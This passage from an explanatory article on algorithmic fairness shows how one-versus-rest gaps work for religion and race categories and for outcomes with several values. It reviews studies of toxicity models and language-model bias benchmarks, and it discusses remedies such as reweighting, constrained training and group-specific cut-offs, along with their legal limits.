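This objection is persuasive when a company uses the result as a certificate of fairness. As in equivalence testing, too little data should not count as a pass. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of performance for every group, such as 70% accuracy. In the stricter of their two versions, a model passes only if the data show with statistical confidence that every group reaches the minimum. A developer with little data on a group then has a reason to collect more. The weighted measure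 is more useful for searching for disparities, because it directs an auditor to the groups where the most people are affected.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) instead enforces fairness only on sets of subgroups that are large enough to measure. This makes training practical, but a set, like any merged category, can hide differences between its subgroups.

### Texts that mention several religions

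A form usually records one religion for each person, but a text can mention several. Suppose moderators have marked some of a website's 1,000 comments as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a conversation.

| Religions mentioned | Comments | Toxic | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians only | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Muslims only | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Both | 50 | 15 | 30% |
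| Neither | 500 | 25 | 5% |

Comments that mention Christians, whether or not they also mention Muslims, have a toxicity rate of 12.9%, compared with 8.5% for all other comments, a gap of +4.4 points. The gap for Muslims is +15.6 points. Both gaps can be positive because 50 comments mention both groups and 500 mention neither. If every comment belonged to exactly one category, the weighted gaps would add up to zero, so they couldn't both be positive.

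Part of the proof about zero gaps also fails. If every gap is zero, each religion's rate still equals the overall rate, but equal rates across religions no longer guarantee zero gaps. For example, comments mentioning each religion could have a rate of 20% while comments that mention no religion have a rate of 5%. Rates can also differ between rows when the gaps are zero. Both gaps would be zero if the four rows were equally large and had rates of 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. This is fairness gerrymandering again, because mentioning Christians and mentioning Muslims are two separate yes-or-no attributes.

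An analyst can restore the original properties by treating each row of the table as a category. That works for two religions, but seven religions have 128 possible combinations.

Research on toxic comments has mostly kept the overlapping categories. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, asked raters to mark every gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability mentioned in 450,000 online comments. Each of these five attributes included an "other" option. For each identity, they compared the comments that mention it with the rest, which they called the "background".

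Of the 1.8 million comments in the full set, 8.0% were toxic. The rate was 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for those that mention men, 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for gay people. All four rates are above the overall rate, which is possible because most comments mention none of these groups.

Since the true rates differ so much, even a perfect model would have large gaps between its predicted rates. Borkan and colleagues therefore measure how well a model separates toxic from harmless comments. One of their measures is the probability that a toxic background comment gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment that mentions the identity. A perfect model has a value of 1, and a low value means the model tends to rate harmless mentions as toxic.

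Two versions of Perspective, a public toxicity model, were tested on 77,000 artificial sentences. For the word "homosexual", the first version scored 0.43, so it usually rated a harmless sentence containing the word as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. A later version, trained to reduce this bias, scored 0.91. In real comments, the bias towards toxic ratings was strongest for mentions of Black, gay or lesbian, and Jewish people, and weakest for mentions of men, Christians and Asian people. These results concern the groups a comment mentions, which may not include its author.

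Later work on detecting which group a post is about often assumed only one group per post. But a post saying that non-white people are at a disadvantage in hiring is about many groups at once. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, train a model to detect every group a post is about. They compare its error rates between every pair of groups instead of comparing each group with the average.

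### Race and religion in tests of language models

Researchers who test language models can avoid some of these problems by writing the texts themselves. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests made of sentences that differ only in the identity they mention, such as "Black" or "white". Differences in the model's responses can't then come from differences in what people usually write about each group. Most of these datasets are only in English, though, and may miss biases that appear in other languages.

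BBQ, a widely used benchmark, describes two people from different groups and asks a question such as which of them was trying to buy drugs. Half of the questions can't be answered from the text, and the correct response to those is that the answer is unknown. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on the BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with socioeconomic status.

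When the text did not contain the answer, five of the models were right at least 99% of the time on questions about race and gender, but Llama 3 was right only 24% of the time. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy was 74% to 93% on questions about race and gender and 67% to 75% on questions about race and socioeconomic status. On the questions about race and socioeconomic status, every model was 10 to 18 percentage points less accurate when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype than when it matched one.

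Boufaied and colleagues also calculated two measures of disparity between intersectional groups, and the results look contradictory. Kearns and colleagues' measure, which is weighted by group size, was between 0.00 and 0.03 in every test, which suggests that the groups' rates were nearly equal. The other measure, differential fairness, is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the ratio of any two groups' rates lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. On the race and gender questions that contained the answer, it was infinite for five of the six models and 2.37 for Llama 3, for which one group's rate was almost 11 times another's.

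The weighted measure was almost bound to be low. BBQ's 15 race labels and two genders make 30 groups, and if these were equally common, none could score above 0.033 even with a difference of 100 percentage points. Differential fairness has the opposite weakness, because it becomes infinite when one group has no favourable answers and another has at least one, which can happen by chance in a small group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that the inventors of differential fairness used a statistical prior to steady the estimates for small groups, which in effect adds a few imaginary records to each group. Publishing each group's rate and number of questions would be more informative than either measure alone.

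BBQ lists "Black", "African" and "African American" separately, so the comparison group for "Black" would include African Americans. It also treats "Jewish" as a race or ethnicity, whereas Borkan and colleagues list it as a religion. BBQ has questions about religion, but neither of its two intersectional sets combines religion with another attribute, so these results can't show how the models treat Muslim women, for example.

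## Outcomes with more than two values

Many outcomes have more than two values. A student can drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, and a bank can offer a large loan, a small one or none. The one-versus-rest method then gives each category one gap per outcome value. If $r_{k,j}$ is the fraction of category $k$'s records with outcome value $j$, the gap is

$$g_{k,j} = r_{k,j} - r_{\text{rest}(k),\,j}.$$

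*Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the same quantity for a model's predictions. The next table applies it to 1,000 invented students of three religions, with gaps in percentage points.

| Category | Students | Dropped out | Still enrolled | Graduated | Gap, dropped out | Gap, still enrolled | Gap, graduated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
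| Hindu | 500 | 20% | 30% | 50% | −7.0 | +7.0 | 0 |
| Muslim | 300 | 35% | 15% | 50% | +16.4 | −16.4 | 0 |
| Christian | 200 | 15% | 35% | 50% | −10.6 | +10.6 | 0 |

A college that counted only graduations would find that every gap is zero. But Muslim students drop out much more often than other students, who are more likely to still be studying and may graduate later.

The outcome and the attribute are independent if and only if all nine gaps are zero, because the earlier proof for yes/no outcomes applies to each outcome value separately.

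### Counting the free gaps

A category's rates add up to 100%, and so do the rates of its rest, so the category's gaps add up to zero. For each outcome value, the gaps weighted by $w_k(1-w_k)$ also add up to zero across the categories, as they do for a yes/no outcome. With $m$ categories and $L$ outcome values, an auditor who knows the shares can therefore work out all $mL$ gaps from

$$(m-1)(L-1)$$

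of them. In the student example, four of the nine gaps are free. Seven religions and three outcomes have 21 gaps, of which 12 are free. With two outcomes the formula gives $m-1$, the number of equality constraints that *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints* (2024) counts for exact demographic parity.

This number is also the chi-square test's degrees of freedom. For the 1,000 students, the statistic is 48.4 with four degrees of freedom. If religion and outcome were unrelated, a value this high would occur in fewer than one in a billion samples.

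If the 12 free gaps are exactly zero, the other nine are too. An auditor with a tolerance still has to check all 21, because several small gaps can add up to a large one. Yaghini and colleagues require every signed gap to be at most the tolerance, which limits how far a category can be ahead for any outcome but not directly how far it can be behind. Suppose there are three outcomes and three equally large categories, and the tolerance is 5 points. One category could have gaps of +5, +5 and −10, and the other two could each have −2.5, −2.5 and +5. All nine gaps satisfy the condition, although the first category is 10 points behind for the third outcome. Applying the tolerance to absolute gaps avoids this.

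The links between outcomes also make it hard to correct them one at a time. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes the constraints as coupled, whereas a yes/no outcome has only one rate to match. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, two people in one group and one person in another. Adjusting each outcome separately makes the groups' average probabilities equal, but each person's probabilities may no longer add up to 100%. Rescaling them to 100% leaves a gap of 10 points between the groups. In one of their experiments, separate adjustment reduced the largest gap to less than 1 point, but rescaling then raised it to over 22 points.

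### Combining the outcomes

With a yes/no outcome, an analyst can usually say which value is favourable. With more than two values this can be less clear, as when a student is "still enrolled". Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, avoid the question by requiring equal rates across categories for every outcome value. They compare each category with the overall average, but the same approach works when comparing each category with the rest.

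An auditor who wants one number must then combine the differences across outcomes as well as categories. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues take the widest pairwise difference for each outcome and report the largest, which is 20 points for the students. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) notes that some researchers instead average the widest differences over the outcomes. For the students, this gives a lower figure of 13.3 points because the average includes the zero for graduation.

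Holistic AI's *Multi-Class Classification*, the documentation of an open-source library, first averages the absolute differences between two categories' rates across outcomes, then lets the user choose the mean or the maximum over pairs. For the students, the mean is 8.9 points and the maximum 13.3. The documentation treats values below 10 points as fair, so the college passes on the mean and fails on the maximum. Dividing outcomes more finely can also lower both values. If the college divided its graduates into five grades, each equally common among graduates of every religion, the maximum would fall to 5.7 points and the college would pass on both settings, even though no student's result had changed.

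### The experiments of Grazioso and colleagues

Grazioso and colleagues tested what happens when an analyst reduces three outcomes to two. Their "one-versus-rest" refers to the outcomes, for example "dropped out" against "enrolled or graduated". They compare groups by the widest pairwise difference, so the experiments don't test the comparison of a category with everyone outside it. (With only two groups, the two comparisons give gaps of the same size.)

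Grazioso and colleagues used two datasets. Adult is a collection of US census records, usually used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They divided the lower earners by education to create three outcomes: low income with less education (39% of records), low income with more education (36%) and high income (25%). They removed the education columns from the model's inputs because those columns would have revealed part of the outcome. The student dataset already has three outcomes: dropped out (32% of students), still enrolled (18%) and graduated (50%).

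In Adult, they compared people by sex, by race and by the two combined, after reducing race to white and non-white. In the student data, they used gender, international status and both together. For every comparison, they trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They split the records into ten parts, or folds, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth. They repeated this until every fold had been the test set, and averaged the ten fairness scores.

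They calculated each score in three ways:

- **Native:** train a model with three outcomes and take the largest difference over all outcomes and all pairs of groups.
- **Reduction after training:** keep the same predictions, but merge two of the outcomes before measuring.
- **Reduction before training:** merge two of the outcomes in the data and train a new yes/no model.

The next table gives the demographic parity results for reduction after training. The three gaps are in the same order as the outcomes above.

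| Data | Groups | Gaps for the three outcomes (points) | Native measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 4.9, 32.3, 27.4 | 32.3 |
| Adult | Race | 10.2, 4.3, 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Adult | Sex and race | 17.4, 33.9, 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Students | Gender | 19.5, 4.0, 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Students | International status | 13.7, 7.4, 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Students | Gender and international status | 39.2, 26.6, 41.4 | 48.4 |

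Grazioso and colleagues conclude that reduction is an unreliable basis for a fairness audit. They find that it mostly understates disparities across all their measures, by about 40 points in the worst cases, and sometimes overstates them. The differences remained when they repeated the student experiments with artificial training records added to balance the groups and outcomes.

### Reading one gap instead of three

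Most of the understatement in demographic parity comes from comparing one outcome's gap with the largest of the three. In Adult, the model predicts "low income with less education" for men and women at rates 4.9 points apart, which is the correct gap for that outcome. Grazioso and colleagues count this as an understatement of 27.4 points because the native measure is 32.3, which is the gap for "low income with more education". An auditor who reports the gaps for all three outcomes would therefore include the full 32.3 points.

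The warning from Grazioso and colleagues still holds for anyone who reports only one outcome. An analyst who chose the wrong outcome in advance would have missed almost all of the difference between men and women. They also point out that a yes/no assessment could formally satisfy the EU AI Act's duty to examine data for bias.

In three rows of the table, the native measure is higher than all three gaps. For international status it is 17.2 points, 3.5 more than the largest gap. This happens because the native measure averages the largest gap from each fold, whichever outcome it belongs to, while each of the three gaps is averaged across folds for a single outcome. If the gaps are 20, 5 and 15 points in one fold and 15, 5 and 20 in another, their averages are 17.5, 5 and 17.5, but the native measure is 20.

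With two groups and three outcomes, the published averages are enough to check this explanation. The three signed differences between the groups add up to zero, so the largest is as big as the other two combined. It is therefore half the sum of all three sizes. This is true in every fold, so it is also true of the averages:

$$\frac{13.66 + 7.39 + 13.32}{2} = 17.19 \text{ points},$$

which is the native result for international status. The same calculation reproduces the native figure, apart from rounding, in all six two-group comparisons, including the two with artificial training records. Taking the maximum within each fold therefore explains the whole remainder.

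With four groups, half the sum is only an upper limit, because the pair of groups that is furthest apart can differ between outcomes. For gender and international status combined, the native figure is 48.4 points, within the required range of 41.4 to 53.6. Confirming the exact figure would require the results for each fold, but the explanation follows from the definitions, because the native measure within a fold is the largest of the three gaps.

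### Measures that do lose information

Reduction after training also loses nothing for conditional demographic parity, which makes the same comparison within strata, or for predictive parity as Grazioso and colleagues extend it. They compare how often each prediction is correct, and merging the other outcomes doesn't change how often a prediction of "dropped out" is correct.

Equalized odds does lose information. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, extend it by requiring every group to have the same confusion matrix, the table of how often people with each true outcome receive each prediction. They reject a weaker version that compares only the correct predictions, because it can matter which wrong diagnosis a patient receives. In the next example, each of two groups has 100 students with each true outcome. The cells show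 how many are predicted to drop out, stay enrolled and graduate.

| True outcome | Predictions for group A | Predictions for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 80, 20, 0 | 80, 0, 20 |
| Still enrolled | 0, 80, 20 | 20, 80, 0 |
| Graduated | 20, 0, 80 | 0, 20, 80 |

Reducing the outcomes one at a time shows no gap between the groups. For every outcome, both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and 80% of the predictions are correct. But the model predicts that 20% of group B's future dropouts will graduate, and none of group A's. If the college gives extra support to students it doesn't expect to graduate, the only future dropouts who don't get it are in group B. The native measure of equalized odds is 20 points, which can't be calculated from the reduced gaps.

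Sabato and colleagues measure unfairness as the smallest fraction of people whom a model treats differently from some common baseline. In this example, the fraction is 20%, and it falls to zero if the analyst treats all wrong predictions as equivalent. They prove that merging predicted outcomes cannot raise their measure.

A full audit of equalized odds needs many more gaps, because the auditor repeats the 21 comparisons for each true outcome. With seven religions and three outcomes, that makes 63 gaps, of which 36 can vary independently. In the student data, the reduced gaps by gender were 9.0, 9.0 and 11.7 points, against a native figure of 14.9. Some of that shortfall may again come from taking the maximum within folds, but the published averages don't show how much.

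Merging outcomes can widen or narrow the accuracy gap between groups, because it changes which predictions count as errors. In the Adult dataset, the model's accuracy differed by 3.7 points between men and women with three outcomes, but by 12.5 points after the two low-income outcomes were merged. Confusing those two outcomes no longer counted as an error, which probably raised accuracy more for women because fewer of them are high earners.

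This overstatement of 8.8 points is the largest that reduction alone produced. Grazioso and colleagues report a larger overstatement of 16.1 points for "still enrolled" in the student data with gender and international status combined. The native difference in accuracy was 24.3 points. Merging outcomes in the same predictions raised it to 28.1, and training a new yes/no model raised it to 40.4, so 12.3 of the 16.1 points came from switching models. A college that uses a three-outcome model should audit that model's predictions, not those of a yes/no model trained for the audit.

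Small groups make the combined student results even harder to interpret. International men are 0.68% of the records, about 30 of 4,424 students, so a test fold contains about three of them. If each had a 50% chance of some prediction, the group's rate in a fold would typically vary by about 29 points from chance alone. For equalized odds, those three students are divided among three true outcomes, so many of the rates depend on one person and must be 0% or 100%. Much of the equalized-odds gap may therefore be noise, both the 61.4 points measured before the researchers added artificial training records and the 90.0 points measured after.

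Averaging over folds doesn't remove this problem, since chance raises the widest difference in every fold. Combining the predictions from all ten folds before calculating any rates would be better. Each student is in exactly one test fold, so the rates for international men would then depend on about 30 students instead of three. For demographic parity, the native measure would also exactly equal the largest of the three reduced gaps.

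## Changing data or decisions until every gap closes

After an audit, an organisation may want to close the gaps, either in its future decisions or in the records it uses to train a model. It can't treat each category as a separate problem, because each one is part of the comparison group for every other category.

In the loan example with A, B and C, the lender approved 30% of A, 30% of B and 60% of C. To raise a category's approval rate to that of its rest, the lender needs $n_k \times \lvert g_k \rvert$ more approvals, which is 40 for A and 65 for B. If the lender makes both changes, the gaps are still −8.7 points for A, −6.0 for B and +12.5 for C. A's rate rises to 46%, as planned, but the extra approvals for B raise the rate of A's rest from 46% to 54.7%.

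Closing one gap can also widen another. If the lender approves 40 more people from A and changes no other decisions, A's gap becomes zero, but B's widens from −18.5 to −24.6 points.

The lender could keep correcting A, then B, then A again. After seven corrections, each rounded up to whole people, A has 150 approvals and B has 210, and both match C's approval rate of 60%. That takes 180 more approvals, rather than the 105 estimated from the original gaps. If the lender can only make 420 loans, it has to move 30 of C's approvals to A and 42 to B to close every gap. These are the shortfalls calculated earlier.

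In general, the lender has to pick one target rate $t$ and change each category's approvals by $n_k(t - r_k)$. Any target gives parity, as the last three rows show.

| Change | A | B | C | Total approvals | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 105 | 240 | 420 | 30.0 |
| Match A and B to their original rests | 115 | 170 | 240 | 525 | 12.5 |
| Raise A and B to 60% | 150 | 210 | 240 | 600 | 0 |
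| Keep the total, with everyone at 42% | 105 | 147 | 168 | 420 | 0 |
| Lower C to 30% | 75 | 105 | 120 | 300 | 0 |

### California's "full equity number"

California's community colleges use one-versus-rest gaps to set targets. According to the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Applied PPG 1 Method* (2022), a college can use the gap to estimate the "full equity number", which is how many more students must achieve an outcome to close the gap. The natural estimate for one group is its size times its gap.

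In the earlier example of persistence rates, this gives 10 more African American students, 4 more American Indian and Alaska Native students and 50 more Hispanic students. If the college met all three targets, the groups would still be behind by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.5 points. These gaps are much smaller than in the loan example because the three groups make up 27% of the students, whereas A and B make up 60% of the applicants.

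The changes would also shift the other groups' gaps. White students would go from 3.7 points ahead of everyone else to 1.6 points behind, with no change in their own persistence rate. The gap for Pacific Islander students, whom the method doesn't flag, would widen from −13.5 to −15.5 points.

Fewer additional students need to persist to remove a group's flag than to close its gap. If 23 more Hispanic students persisted, their gap would fall just inside the margin of error, so a college that aimed only to avoid the flag could stop less than halfway to closing the gap. The Chancellor's Office also looks for gaps by gender within a group, for example among Hispanic women. Adding the number of additional students needed for Hispanic women to the number for all Hispanic students would count some students twice, because each additional Hispanic woman who persists counts towards both.

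### Levelling down

The last row of the loan table shows a problem with using zero gaps as a goal. The lender takes loans away from 120 people in C, and nobody in A or B gains one. Refusing all 1,000 applicants would close the gaps just as well. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. If equality is good in itself, then a change that harms some people and helps no one is good in at least one way.

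One reply is that equality is only one value among several, so a change can be better in one respect but worse overall. Another is that lowering the highest rate sometimes helps people. When the number of loans, jobs or university places is fixed, one category can gain only if another loses. The highest rate may also be too high if the lender has been careless with applicants from C.

In the earlier invented figures on repayment, the lender refused 90 people in A who would have repaid, so all 75 extra approvals needed to reach 60% could go to creditworthy applicants. It refused only 60 such people in B, so at least 45 of B's 105 extra loans would go to people who would default, which could hurt them as well as the lender. Keeping the total at 420 avoids this, but C then loses 72 approvals. At most 30 of those would have gone to people who would default, so at least 42 creditworthy people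 in C would lose a loan.

Both routes end with zero gaps, so the gaps can't show which did more harm. An organisation that reports a correction should therefore publish each category's rate before and after the correction, and preferably how many people gained and how many lost.

### Removing or reweighting records

A lender can correct three rates by hand but needs an algorithm to correct a model with dozens of inputs. The first kind of algorithm changes the training records but leaves past decisions unchanged.

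In the loan data, the reweighting formula described earlier gives applicants from A and B a weight of 1.4 if they were approved and 0.83 if they were refused. For applicants from C, the corresponding weights are 0.7 and 1.45. The weighted approvals are then 105, 147 and 168, which match the table row that keeps the total unchanged. One pass is enough because the weights move every category to the overall rate, which stays the same. But Ionescu and colleagues found that a model trained on weighted records can still produce unequal predictions.

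An analyst can delete records instead. Deleting 300 refusals from A and B would leave all three categories with a rate of 60%, while deleting about 171 of C's approvals would leave them all at 30%. The second option removes fewer records, but a model trained on the result would learn to approve fewer people. An analyst who tries to delete as little as possible may therefore end up levelling down.

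FairDo, a tool by Duong and Conrad, automates the choice of records with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 200 candidate selections of the training records and scores each one with a discrimination measure supplied by the user. It then combines and randomly alters the better selections to make new ones, repeating the process for 400 generations. Because each score covers the whole dataset, the search takes all categories into account when improving the figure for any one of them.

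The next table shows the results for combinations of attributes, averaged over ten runs. The score is based on differences between the combinations, and zero means equal rates.

| Data | Protected attributes | Score before | Score after | Combinations before | Combinations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race (5 categories), sex | 31% | 16% | 10 | 10 |
| Bank marketing | Job (12), marital status (4) | 33% | 15% | 48 | 46.2 |
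| COMPAS | Race (6), sex, age group (3) | 100% | 17% | 34 | 28.8 |

When FairDo treated each attribute separately, the scores fell from 20% to 13%, from 24% to 5% and from 30% to 5%, and no group lost all its records. The improvement for combinations in COMPAS is overstated because the tool deleted every record for about five of the 34 groups. A group without records has no outcome rate and therefore no gap, but a model trained on the remaining data has no examples from that group. Anyone who uses deletion should keep a minimum number of records for each group.

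Duong and Conrad then trained four types of model on the original and reduced datasets and tested them on unaltered records. Performance, measured by how well a model ranks people with the outcome above people without it, fell by only 1–3%. On the bank data, a random forest's discrimination score fell from 38% to 15% when it was trained on the reduced dataset, with a 2% loss of performance. That is a good trade-off, but 15% is still a large disparity.

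### Constrained training

The second kind of algorithm leaves the records alone and makes parity a condition of training. Boubekraoui and colleagues generalise an existing method, exponentiated gradient, to outcomes with several values and to more than one fairness criterion at a time. It works as follows:

1. Write each parity condition as a number $\gamma_i$ that should not exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$. One condition limits how far A's predicted rate can be above the overall rate, and another limits how far it can be below. Three categories and a yes/no outcome need six conditions.
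2. Give every condition a penalty $\lambda_i$, all equal at the start.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on records whose weights and, where necessary, labels reflect the penalties, so that predictions that worsen a heavily penalised gap cost more.
4. Measure how far this classifier breaks each condition, and update the penalties.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until further rounds would make little difference.

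The update in step 4 is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,(\gamma_i - \varepsilon_i), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{B\,e^{\theta_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{\theta_j}},$$

where $\theta_i$ starts at zero and is a running score for condition $i$, $\eta$ sets the size of each step and $B$ limits the total penalty. If a classifier helps A but leaves B further behind, B's penalty rises and the next classifier has to respond. The algorithm therefore corrects all the categories together, which is what the lender failed to do by closing A's and B's gaps separately.

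The number of rounds needed grows slowly as categories are added. Boubekraoui and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds with $n$ conditions, the distance from the best possible solution is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log(n+1)}/\sqrt{T}$, plus any error in the training step. Seven religions and three outcomes produce 42 conditions instead of six, but this raises the limit by only 39%.

The final model is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. For each new person, it picks a classifier at random, in proportion to how often training produced that classifier. Two applicants with identical records can therefore get different decisions, which a lender might find hard to explain to the applicant it refused.

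Boubekraoui and colleagues compared the method with ordinary logistic regression. Three of their multi-outcome datasets have race or religion as the protected attribute. The gaps below are the largest across the possible outcomes, for the version of the method that enforces demographic parity.

| Data | Attribute | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
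| Contraceptive choices in Indonesia | Religion | 11.7 | 7.5 | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Drug use | Race | 21.3 | 8.2 | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| Crime in US communities | Race | 38.2 | 19.3 | 47.4% | 34.3% |

The method barely reduced accuracy on the first two datasets. On the crime data, whose records are communities rather than people, it halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 13 points. Always predicting the most common level of crime would be right 24% of the time, so the constrained model kept less than half of the original model's advantage over that baseline. A version that instead enforced equalized odds kept accuracy at 44.7% but left a gap of 29.6 points.

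These figures don't show how well the method works for an attribute with many categories. The conditions in step 1 allow any number of categories, but the measures of the remaining gap compare only a privileged group with an unprivileged one. Gaps among the merged categories could remain, as with the two-group COMPAS model of Lee and colleagues.

### Adjusting decisions afterwards

The third kind of algorithm changes how a trained model's estimates become decisions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, AAAI, 2026) derives the most accurate way to do this when every category's rate must stay within a tolerance of the overall rate. The result covers attributes with any number of categories, and treats each combination of several attributes as a separate category.

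If the decision can depend on the category, each category gets its own cut-off. Let $c$ be the ordinary cut-off, such as a 50% chance of repayment. For demographic parity, their formula simplifies to

$$t_k = c + \frac{\lambda_k}{w_k} - \sum_j \lambda_j,$$

where the numbers $\lambda_k$ can be positive or negative and are just large enough to bring the gaps within the tolerance. Multiplying by the shares and adding up gives

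$$\sum_k w_k t_k = c.$$

The average cut-off, weighted by the categories' shares, therefore stays the same. If a lender with a cut-off of 50% lowers it to 44% for A and B, it has to raise it to 59% for C. So the most accurate way to reach parity usually lowers some categories' rates and raises others'. A lender can reach parity without lowering any rate, but it will usually make more mistakes.

If the decision can't depend on the applicant's category, the best rule sets the cut-off at the average of the category cut-offs, weighting each by the probability that the applicant belongs to that category. An applicant with a 70% chance of being in C and a 30% chance of being in A would face a cut-off of 54.5%.

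An analyst estimates both sets of probabilities from data and then searches for suitable values of $\lambda_k$. Yang and colleagues used a grid search, which is easy for two categories. But ten values for each of seven religions make ten million combinations, so problems with many categories need one of the faster optimisation methods they describe.

They also built a training method from the same theory and tested both methods on Adult and COMPAS, using gender, race and the two combined. Their methods balanced accuracy and parity better than existing ones in most comparisons, especially when the model couldn't use the protected attributes. The training method often did better than adjusting decisions afterwards, most clearly on COMPAS.

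#### Language models that outsiders can't retrain

Adjusting decisions afterwards is particularly useful for commercial language models, because a customer usually can't change how they were trained. The customer can tell the model to treat groups equally, but such instructions have inconsistent effects. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, use the model's answers as raw material for a small separate classifier. One of their tests predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, with race in five categories:

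1. Describe the person to the language model without mentioning race or sex, and ask whether their income is above $50,000.
2. Ask for the person's race twice, once on the assumption that the income is above $50,000 and once on the assumption that it isn't.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, and combine these into ten probabilities, one for each pairing of race and income.
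4. Correct the ten probabilities using people whose race and income are known. The test used 10,000 such records for training.
5. Find the most accurate rule, based on a weighted sum of the ten probabilities, that keeps the widest difference between races within a chosen tolerance.

Step 5 solves for all five races at once. The user can repeat it with different tolerances and choose among the resulting classifiers. For a new person, the language model answers the same questions and the rule determines the decision.

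The most accurate classifier based on the language models started with a large disparity, 30.5 points between the races with the highest and lowest predicted rates. A crude way to shrink that difference is to ignore the model for some randomly chosen people and give them the most common answer. Xian and colleagues found that the fairness algorithms were generally more accurate than this method at the same level of parity. They summarise each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against disparity, so their comparison doesn't give a single figure for the accuracy lost.

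The method needs few labelled records because the final classifier has only ten inputs, instead of the 810 in the original data. In a separate test on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, it beat classifiers trained on the original data when there were fewer than 1,000 training records. With more records, its performance levelled off and the other classifiers did better.

Asking the language model about race usually helped, but not on COMPAS, where a classifier using its answers distinguished African-American from Caucasian defendants with a balanced accuracy of only 66% (chance is 50%). A rule that depends on a person's probable race can't reliably correct a disparity if race is predicted that poorly.

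### Race or religion as part of the decision

Separate cut-offs raise a legal problem. With cut-offs of 44% and 59%, the lender approves an applicant from A who has a 50% chance of repaying and refuses one from C with the same chance, solely because they belong to different categories. Yang and colleagues warn that changing a model's outputs may raise legal concerns, though one of their own methods does this.

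Under the EU definition of direct discrimination, the applicant from C could argue that the lender treated someone in a comparable situation more favourably because of religion. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or religion in employment-related tests. An employer that closed every gap in its test results by using different cut-offs for these groups would therefore break the law.

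Replacing the recorded category with a probability doesn't clearly solve the problem, because the decision still depends on a guess about the applicant's race or religion. A wrong guess can hold someone to a stricter cut-off meant for another group. Reweighting and constrained training carry less of this risk because they can use the attribute during training and leave it out of the decision. The finished model may still rely on proxies for the attribute, such as an address.

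A lender can also look for the rule that produces the gap. Suppose the lender requires five years at the same address, few applicants from A meet this requirement, and it barely helps to predict repayment. Dropping the requirement for everyone would probably narrow A's gap without making any decision depend on the applicant's category, though the gap might not close completely.
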